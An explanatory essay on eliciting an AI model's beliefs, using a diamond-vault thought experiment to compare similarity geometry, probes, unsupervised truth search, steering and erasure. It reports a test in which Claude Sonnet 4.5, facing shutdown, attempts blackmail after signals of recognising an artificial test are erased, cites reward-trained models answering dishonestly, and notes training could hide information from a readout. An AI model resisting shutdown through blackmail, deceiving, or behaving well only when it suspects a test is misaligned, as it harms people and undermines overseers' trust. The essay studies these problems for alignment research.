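Suppose the owner is looking at fake footage after a theft and knows that the diamond is gone. If we could swap in "the diamond is in place", the owner's brain should enter roughly the state it has in the ordinary situation. We have a recording of that state, so we can use it as the target.

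Satchel Grant tested the objective on pairs of recurrent counting networks. During training, he treated one network as if he could only record from it. He could then check the results by performing the swaps, since it was in fact a network. The objective did better than two kinds of stitching in the inaccessible direction and matched the full method in the other. With a real brain, that check would require stimulation, such as optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Grant suggests training on recordings first and keeping stimulation for the final evaluation.

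Without that evaluation, the method can produce a false match. Suppose the inaccessible system works like B, and the researcher chooses the recordings by whether the diamond is in place. Changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 then produces exactly the recorded target, so the swap scores as a success under the objective, although the coordinate has no effect on B's answer. Choosing recordings by the system's answer instead would favour the second coordinate, which B does use, but only if the recordings include situations where the footage misrepresents whether the diamond is in place. The objective measures closeness to a recorded state, which is a geometric criterion, instead of an effect on behaviour.

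### Predicting brains from models and models from brains

Most work that calls a network brain-like relies on a simpler test, *forward predictivity*, which measures how well a weighted sum of the model's activations predicts each recorded neuron's response. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) made it part of Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark. The regression fits these weights using 90 per cent of the images, then predicts responses to the rest.

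Some areas of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and so do some units in neural networks. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those areas. So a weighted sum of a network's units can predict a face area well even after researchers remove the face units.

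*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding out which kind of map is needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's, and allowing only that kind between models and brains. Matching single neurons one to one is too strict, while a very flexible map can hide differences.

Another check is to predict a model's activations from brain activity. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) made predictions in both directions between human brains and 29 networks, and found that the better a network recognised images, the less its layers followed the brain's hierarchy. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced a measure of how well neurons predict each model unit, and found that models predict macaque neurons much better than the neurons predict models. Predictions between two monkeys are symmetric, which suggests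 that the gap reflects a real mismatch.

In the vault example, suppose a brain carries only *d*, and a model carries both *d* and *c*. The model predicts the brain perfectly. The brain predicts one of the model's two units perfectly and the other not at all, so reverse predictivity averages 50 per cent. A model can therefore have a high forward score and still represent much that the brain doesn't.

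Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the gap. They trained an image network without labels and added a penalty that concentrated the variance of one layer in fewer directions. They compared the layer with 168 recording sites in macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. Reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent, and the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20 to 31 per cent.

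Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss of forward predictivity as modest, but working back from the combined scores, forward predictivity seems to have fallen from nearly half or more to about a third. The gain in reverse predictivity is also ambiguous. In the vault, deleting *c* from the model raises reverse predictivity to 100 per cent without adding anything the brain has. A layer that varies in fewer directions may likewise be easier to predict mainly because there is less in it to predict.

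Neither direction measures causal role. In the vault, both scores are the same whether the model is A or B. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, connect the scores to behaviour. The model units that neurons predict best are better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. This is again a correlation, but researchers could test whether the best-predicted units play a causal role in the model by silencing them and checking whether the model's mistakes become less like people's.

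## What a readout of a model's beliefs has to get right

The owner of the vault needs to know whether the diamond is there when the footage may be fake. The predictor doesn't need to resemble a human brain for that. Christiano and colleagues start with the obvious approach of training a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the situations they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The owner then hopes the reporter will also be right about situations nobody understands.

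### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that stands for the diamond and turns it into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and reports that. In the simplest version of the vault, the direct translator outputs *d*. If the owner believes whatever the camera shows, the human simulator outputs *c*. On days when the camera is accurate, *d* equals *c*, so the two reporters agree on every label.

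The owner can rule out a reporter that outputs *c* by covering the camera while a guard stands next to the diamond. The guard's label is then 1, but *c* is 0. However, a better human simulator would also pass this test, because it could predict *h*, the conclusion people would reach after checking everything they can.

| Situation | *d* | *c* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera shows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
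| Diamond stolen, camera shows none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond in place, camera covered, guard sees it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond stolen, fake footage that nobody can detect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every label comes from a person, so every label equals *h*. The direct translator matches *h* in the first three situations, the only ones people can label correctly, so it scores the same as the human simulator there. If someone unknowingly labels an undetectable theft, they will label it 1, and training will favour the simulator.

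Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would distinguish a reporter that reports the model's beliefs from one that predicts what people would conclude. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label their own tricks. But a reporter could still match those labels by predicting what people would conclude if they thought of every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could help people learn more about the world, but a theft might still exploit something people don't understand even with that help.

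These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the predictor has already computed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that simple probes usually recover a model's latent knowledge even when its output is untruthful.

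### What geometry and causal effects leave open

We can't use similarity geometry to choose between the reporters in the original vault, because exchanging *d* and *c* preserves every distance. Comparing the predictor with its owner can even favour the wrong reporter. An owner who judges only by the footage is in the same state of mind during a theft with fake footage as on an ordinary day, so the owner's similarity matrix groups the situations by *c*. Over the four original situations, its linear CKA is 1 with a network that carries only *c* and 0 with a network that carries only *d*. We could tell the owner the truth about each situation before collecting their judgements, but we would already need to know it ourselves.

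Causal influence on behaviour isn't enough either. The system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, so *h*, the variable for what people will conclude, could have a large effect on its choices. Changing *h* from "satisfied" to "alarmed" would make the system reject a plan, while changing *d* might make no difference. An owner who searched for the variable that most influences the system's choices would find *h*.

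The order of computation is not a reliable way to separate what happens to the diamond from what people will believe happened to it. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the computation, since the predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. From the success of the tampering, the predictor can compute that people won't believe there was a theft before it can compute whether there will be one.

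A more specific causal test works better. In another of their examples, the thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen, which rips long after the theft. If we change the predictor's variable for the diamond to "in place", the predicted footage after the rip should show a diamond. If we change only its variable for what the owner believes today, the footage should still show an empty pedestal. So the two variables have different causal roles, even though they have the same value on every labeled example.

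This test requires thefts that affect some of the footage, because training would otherwise be unlikely to teach the predictor to represent them. It also requires a restricted class of alignment maps, because an unrestricted map can make almost any causal model fit.

### When a state counts as a belief

Philosophers have proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, BERT might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a state of BERT can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun.

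Not everyone thinks misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call it redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. We still need to choose a notion of information that allows for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that a diamond is in the vault only if the diamond is there.

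A belief readout has to report false beliefs as well as true ones, because a thief may fool the predictor too. If that happens, a correct readout should report that the diamond is in the vault. A probe that outputs "gone" would be more useful for detecting the theft, but it would misreport what the predictor believes.

It can also be unclear whether a state is wrong about one thing or right about another. Geiger and colleagues point out that a network that almost follows a simple algorithm may perfectly follow a more complicated one with the exceptions built in. If a variable equals *h*, we could call it a sometimes mistaken belief about the diamond or a correct belief about what people will conclude. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, or the one the system corrects itself towards. In the vault example, if we showed the predictor the ripped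 screen and asked what happened at noon, a variable for the diamond's location at noon should change, but one for what the owner concluded at noon should not.

Lampinen and colleagues adopt a shorter standard, citing the philosopher Rosa Cao. We can treat a pattern of activity as a representation to the extent that we can reliably decode the expected content from it and that changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. For example, recreating the pattern that a stimulus produces should cause the usual response even when the stimulus is absent.

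Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for beliefs in language models, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the readout is mostly right about claims on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its answers are roughly consistent, stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to logical combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding the state works across different subjects.
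- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to decide what to output.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model which to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, we have evidence that it was using that belief. Such tests are harder when we don't know what the model is trying to do, because truthful and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but produce different outputs.

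The human simulator meets the criteria on this list worryingly well. Its answer, *h*, is accurate wherever people can check it. People's conclusions are fairly coherent and cover most subjects, and a system that seeks approval has a use for them. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge much of this problem, noting that being accepted by scientists coincides with truth on any usable test set, and that "most Westerners believe this" can be as coherent as "this is true". Only the phrase "appropriate for belief" seems to exclude *h*, and to apply that phrase we need to know what sets the variable and what else the variable affects.

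Christiano and colleagues come closer to excluding *h*. One informal sign they give that a model knows a fact is that a feature of its computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation itself causes the model to perform better. Network A's task is to report whether the diamond is there, so it performs well only if its first coordinate tracks the diamond. Network B's second coordinate also matches the diamond on most days, but B would do its task just as well without that match.

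### Four difficult cases

None of these lists includes similarity geometry, though uniformity is similar in that it requires a single direction for truth. The table shows how similarity scores and swaps perform in four cases where a readout could go wrong.

| Case | Example | Similarity geometry | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network carries information it doesn't use | *d* in network B | Matches network A | Correctly show no effect |
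| A variable drives the answer but doesn't track the diamond | *c* in network B | Can't tell *c* from *d* | Show an effect |
| A belief affects no behaviour that anyone tests | *d* in B, with an alarm that nobody monitors | Matches network A | Show no effect, although *d* has one |
| A stand-in tracks the diamond only on familiar inputs | A network that carries and outputs only whether a lamp is on | Matches a network that carries only *d*, on familiar inputs | All succeed on familiar inputs |

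Neither method can distinguish unused information from untested beliefs. In a network with two hidden units, we can tell them apart by inspecting the weights. In a large model we can only test more outputs, and a belief may matter only in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. A failed swap is therefore good evidence that *d* doesn't explain the answers we tested, but weaker evidence that the model has no belief about the diamond. Probes and similarity scores can detect a belief before it affects anything, which is a reason to keep using them to find candidates.

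It isn't enough to steer a model and watch its output change, as the variable that drives B's answer shows. If we label B's output as the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?", changing *c* reliably changes that answer. We discover the mistake only if we choose the swaps by whether the diamond is in place.

Both methods fail on the lamp, because on familiar days it is on exactly when the diamond is in place. To find the mistake, the owner has to break the lamp, or remove the diamond while the lamp stays on. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a real case of this kind, in which the accuracy of probes for truth on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences.

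### What the readout is for

An owner who only wants to locate the diamond on days like those already tested can use any reliable correlate, including the unused *d* in network B or even the lamp. The owner needs to check the probe on days that weren't in its training data, but doesn't need to show that the predictor uses what the probe reads. A good similarity score can suggest that a readout will transfer from another network, but testing the readout directly is simpler.

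An owner who wants to know why the model acted as it did needs causal evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might rely on a candidate's gender but give other reasons for its recommendation. To find out whether it does, we have to change the gender variable in its activations and see whether the recommendation changes. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to see how we could demand more than a causal explanation for one precisely specified behaviour in one system at one time.

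But Geiger and colleagues add that we are rarely in this position, because we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same. We expect the child to judge arrows too, but only if the child's mind turns a pair of arrows into the right value of the same internal variable. Successful swaps with shapes and faces don't guarantee this. They conclude that causal role is not enough for such predictions. The variables must also be native to the way the system works, and we may need to know how it learns. They cite a study by Huang and others, in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

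Further training can break a readout if the model loses information it doesn't use, as B could lose *d*, or moves information it does use, as happened when the weights of Braun and colleagues' networks drifted. The owner therefore has to refit and retest the readout after further training. This is especially important if the owner penalises the predictor whenever the readout outputs "gone", since training can then reduce the penalty by moving *d* to where the readout can't detect it.

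### The strongest case for geometry

Geometry affects how a network will learn, even when it makes no difference to what the network does now. Suppose we train only the output weights **w**, so that the output in situation *i* is **w** · **h***ᵢ*. If the output is too low by an amount *e*, one step of gradient descent on the squared error adds η*e***h***ᵢ* to the weights, where η sets the size of the step. The output in any other situation *j* then changes by

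η*e*(**h***ᵢ* · **h***ⱼ*).

The dot product is an entry in the similarity matrix, before centring. It determines how far a correction in one situation carries over to another. Networks A and A′ give the same answers, and both get a perfect score when we swap *d*. But suppose we raise their outputs slightly on an ordinary day, when the diamond is in place and the camera shows it. In A, half of that change carries over to a theft with fake footage, because the relevant dot products are 1 and 2. In A′, which represents the camera three times as strongly, they are 9 and 10, so nine tenths of the change carries over. A′ will learn to trust the camera much faster, and the causal test gives no warning of this. (If we train the earlier layers too, the spread depends on more than the hidden states.)

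The strength of a feature can also determine which reporter we get. Suppose the predictor's state is (*d*, *c*, *h*), and the owner labels the three situations that people understand, then fits a linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Both *d* and *h* fit the labels perfectly, so the classifier uses both. This table shows the classifier's output for the undetectable theft.

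| Hidden state | Classifier's score | Boundary | Answer for the undetectable theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*d*, *c*, *h*) | 1 | 1 | Undecided |
| (2*d*, *c*, *h*) | 1 | 2.5 | Gone |
| (*d*, *c*, 2*h*) | 4 | 2.5 | In the vault |

Doubling *d* makes the classifier answer as a direct translator would, and doubling *h* makes it answer as a human simulator would. In both cases, the predictor's other outputs can stay the same if we adjust its output weights to compensate. An owner who knew that the predictor represents people's conclusions more strongly than it represents the diamond would have good reason to distrust the classifier, no matter how well it did on the labelled situations.

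So an owner who needs a readout to stay accurate under change needs both kinds of evidence. Causal tests help identify which variable stands for the diamond, and the geometry of the predictor's states helps predict how readouts will respond to that variable and how further training will affect it. This is a reason to measure the predictor's geometry, but it is not a reason to match it to a person's.

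### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have proposed a third criterion, which is statistical. They ask which hidden variables two observers must have in common if they make the same predictions about what they observe. Take two observations, such as the reading of a scale under the diamond and the report of a guard. A hidden variable is a *natural latent* for them if it meets two conditions:

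- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either observation is enough to determine the variable.

If the scale and the guard are reliable, the diamond's presence or absence in the vault meets both conditions. It is the reason the two agree, and it can be determined from either one.

Suppose that another observer makes the same predictions but explains the agreement with a different variable, M, and we know only that M meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that M determines the natural latent. In the exact case, we can compute the natural latent from either the scale or the guard's report alone. Given M, the scale and the report are independent, so the two computed values are also independent. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant.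 So given M, the natural latent has only one possible value. If both observers' variables are natural latents, each determines the other. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

Unlike the other two criteria, this gives us a reason, before we start looking, to expect a human concept to have a counterpart in a model. The result doesn't depend on how the model arranges its activations, so it would apply even to an encrypted state. But for the same reason it doesn't locate the counterpart or show whether the model uses it, and the translation could be too complicated to find. It also assumes that both observers make the same predictions, which may not be true of an owner and a predictor that understands much more.

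The choice of observations matters too. If the two observations are frames of the same footage, the natural latent is *c*, what the camera shows. Each frame reveals *c*, and once we know *c*, one frame adds little information about the other. The diamond's presence, *d*, fails the redundancy condition because no frame of fake footage reveals it. Adding the scale and the guard helps only against thieves who can't fool them. If a thief leaves a replica of the right weight and the guard accepts it, the observations again share only *h*, the fact that something in the vault passes for the diamond. To make *d* the natural latent, the owner needs observations that the thief can't fake, and may not know which those are.

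## Belief probes tested by intervention

The owner of the vault can't check a readout in the situations that matter most, because nobody knows the truth there. Researchers have mostly tested readouts in cases where they know the truth, such as board games and simple factual statements.

### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

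Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc there. They repeated the edit in each later layer, since those layers could otherwise draw on unedited activations. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board, so the researchers could count the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that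 no legal game can produce, where the network can't have memorised the right moves, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe for mine, theirs or empty classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with at most about 75 per cent for a linear probe for black, white or empty.

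Black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "theirs" on even turns. Whether a disc is black therefore depends on the combination of its owner and the turn. This is the XOR problem again, so no weighted sum of the two can compute the answer, and the nonlinear probe had to do part of the conversion from owner to color itself. Li and colleagues' edits still worked because the turn is fixed during an edit, so changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner.

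Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the more complicated edit. The concept that was easiest to decode was also easy to manipulate. Someone who had searched only for a linear direction for "black" would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

### Truth directions

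Language models may also have to track whether a statement is true, even though nobody has labelled this for them. Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to label uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", as true or false.

They first swapped hidden states between a true statement about Toronto and a false one about Chicago. States at the end of the statement strongly affected the model's label, so they looked for a truth direction there. They compared three ways of finding one:

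- *Logistic regression* fits weights that separate labelled true statements from labelled false ones.
- *Mass-mean probing* subtracts the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones.
- *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) uses pairs of opposite statements without labels.

To test a direction, the researchers added it to the model's hidden states for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, or subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers didn't change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true statements true, or the reverse. None of the probes were trained on the Spanish statements.

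| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
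| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods produced probes with very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but in the smaller model the mass-mean directions often had more than twice the effect of the others. The gap was much smaller in the larger model.

Marks and Tegmark explain why logistic regression can find a direction that is good for reading a feature but poor for changing it. In the network whose two hidden units carry *d* + *c* and *c*, a probe reads *d* by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding half of that vector to the state raises *d* by 1 but also lowers *c* by ½. The difference between the average states with and without the diamond is (1, 0), and adding it raises *d* by 1 without changing *c*.

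Changes to the training data that made probes more accurate sometimes increased the directions' effect and sometimes reduced it. Adding negated statements to the city statements made probes more accurate on other topics and increased the directions' effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but reduced the mass-mean direction's effect in turning false into true from 0.71 to 0.26.

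The probes in the last two rows of the table learned to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. They did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the mass-mean direction still had an effect of 0.70. This may be partly because true Spanish statements are much more probable than false ones (correlation 0.95). A direction can therefore change whether a model labels a statement true without reliably distinguishing true statements from false ones.

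Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe using such uncontroversial statements. In the vault, that is the difference between *d* and *h*.

### Searching without labels

CCS seems well suited to the vault because it doesn't need anyone to label an undetectable theft. Burns and colleagues, who introduced it, start from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and form two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They normalise the activations to remove the difference that these words make by themselves. They then train a probe to assign the two texts probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimise

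(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term requires the probabilities of opposite answers to add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for giving both answers a probability of one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. If the probe sets *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 for questions with the feature, and reverses them for the others, both terms are 0. A probe that tracks whether the camera shows a diamond can therefore satisfy the condition as well as one that tracks whether the diamond is in the vault.

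The feature the probe finds depends on the model and the training method, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this too. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and tried to recover whether each review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. Two simpler methods, based on clustering and principal component analysis, also found the random word.

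In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, with texts on various topics, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where her views were relevant.

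Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. This is the same bias towards high-variance features that Lampinen and colleagues found in similarity scores. Here, it causes a probe meant to detect truth to detect somebody's opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test the directions by intervention, but Marks and Tegmark's table shows that CCS can find a direction with a causal effect when the pairs differ mainly in truth.

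### Erasing what a probe reads

Researchers can also erase the information that a probe uses, instead of pushing activations along a direction, and see whether the model does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do much better than guessing the most common answer.

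They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common answer | BERT's accuracy after erasing the property | BERT's accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
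| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find where phrases start, but BERT's predictions didn't depend on that information at its last layer. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than erasing random directions, so BERT probably used it. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because erasing them removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

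Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a successful probe doesn't imply that the model uses the property. The phrase result also depended on the task. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, slightly more than the random control did.

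*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applies a similar test to a more recent language model, Minerva-7B. It reports that a linear probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77 at the best layer. Removing what the probe had found changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no more than removing a direction for an unrelated word did.

### Steering more recent models

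Recent steering experiments give mixed results, partly because they measure different kinds of behaviour. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that pushing activations along mass-mean directions switched almost all true-or-false labels in models from several families, although the method was less reliable in Qwen models. The researchers searched for the layer and strength that switched the most labels, so the results reflect the best settings they found rather than arbitrary ones.

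The effect was smaller when a model had to answer in its own words. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correctness on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and then steered answers to the other 617. Accuracy differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push away from correctness and the strongest push towards it. Random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned one had no significant effect. The paper judged correctness by comparing the words in each answer with those in the reference answers, which is a fairly crude measure.

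The direction that transfers best between topics isn't necessarily the best one for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates general truth directions from domain-specific ones, using a variant of Elazar and colleagues' erasure method. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering with most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers more, while steering with the general one made it favour them less. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough to monitor a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour may require domain-specific ones.

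Two equally accurate probes can also differ in their effect on the model because of where they read its state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was asked about events after its training data ended, and either made up an answer or declined to give one. For questions where the model had made up an answer, pushing along a probe's direction at the end of the prompt raised the share of responses that began with a refusal from 0 to 100 per cent as the push grew stronger. A probe fitted to the same state before normalisation was just as accurate, but its direction had half the effect.

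The more effective direction was only one linear step from the model's output, so the paper treats it as the place where the model writes its decision to refuse, not the process that reaches the decision. A similar test with a direction for correctness had no effect.

Tests on models that answer dishonestly are harder to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), training by reward produced a model that never answered truthfully in trials with a "rival", although a linear probe could still recover the truth perfectly from its activations. Small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. But the largest of these pushes was only 8.6 per cent of the typical size of the activations, and because the model never answered truthfully without them, the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

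The effect of steering can depend heavily on its strength. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a pilot experiment where steering along a dishonesty direction had negligible or inconsistent effects across models, which led the researchers to change how they calibrated the steering strength. A failed attempt to steer may therefore mean that the intervention was too weak or was applied at the wrong layer.

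### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a readout from causal effects instead of labels. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the same word position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. On average, moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the matrix of derivatives it averages.

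When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the component for "spider" with one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

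This could be because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

They also built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the activations from several texts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part in 90 questions.

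| What the researchers swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The part made of lens directions | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions for the concept held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the variance was therefore in the remainder, which had less causal effect, and even that effect depended largely on the lens directions. A similarity score would give the remainder much more weight than the lens directions. Because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output, their influence on the model's output is unsurprising. The finding that they also carry the hidden steps of its reasoning is more informative.

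The study of Minerva-7B compared this lens with its linear probe. Within the layers it examined, the lens detected the correct answer in 25 of the model's 29 errors, while the probe detected it in 14. Interventions with the lens also worked better than those with the probe. But better reading did not always go with better intervention. A simpler lens, which skips the Jacobian, was worse at reading but about as good at intervening.

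Gurnee and colleagues also found something close to a belief that affects behaviour. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers erased the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised that the scenario was artificial, although it still refrained from blackmail in most runs after the erasure.

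The lens has a more basic limitation as a belief readout. It returns a list of words and, as Gurnee and colleagues note, doesn't show how the model combines them. If the lens showed "diamond" and "gone", the vault's owner wouldn't know whether the predictor believed the diamond was gone, was considering the possibility, or expected the owner to believe it.

### Does the model normally use the direction?

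A successful push along a direction shows that a model responds to the change, but not that the model makes such changes itself in ordinary operation. The direction for likely text illustrates this problem, since pushing along it affected results on Marks and Tegmark's true-or-false task. A strong push may also work by creating states that the model never produces on its own.

Even the Othello network gives some support to this objection. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in those positions still changed its moves as predicted, with only 0.112 errors on average. The edits show that this representation can influence the moves,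 but not that the network always relies on it.

The objection is weaker when an intervention stays close to what the model does naturally. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests directions for a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B by replacing one person's value along the direction with another person's. This changes the model's internal state only by as much as the two people already differ along that direction. The test is whether the model's answer changes to the second person's decade. The paper compares ordinary probes with directions found by distributed alignment search, and argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail such tests. This makes sense, since such a probe can amplify a weak signal that the rest of the network barely responds to.

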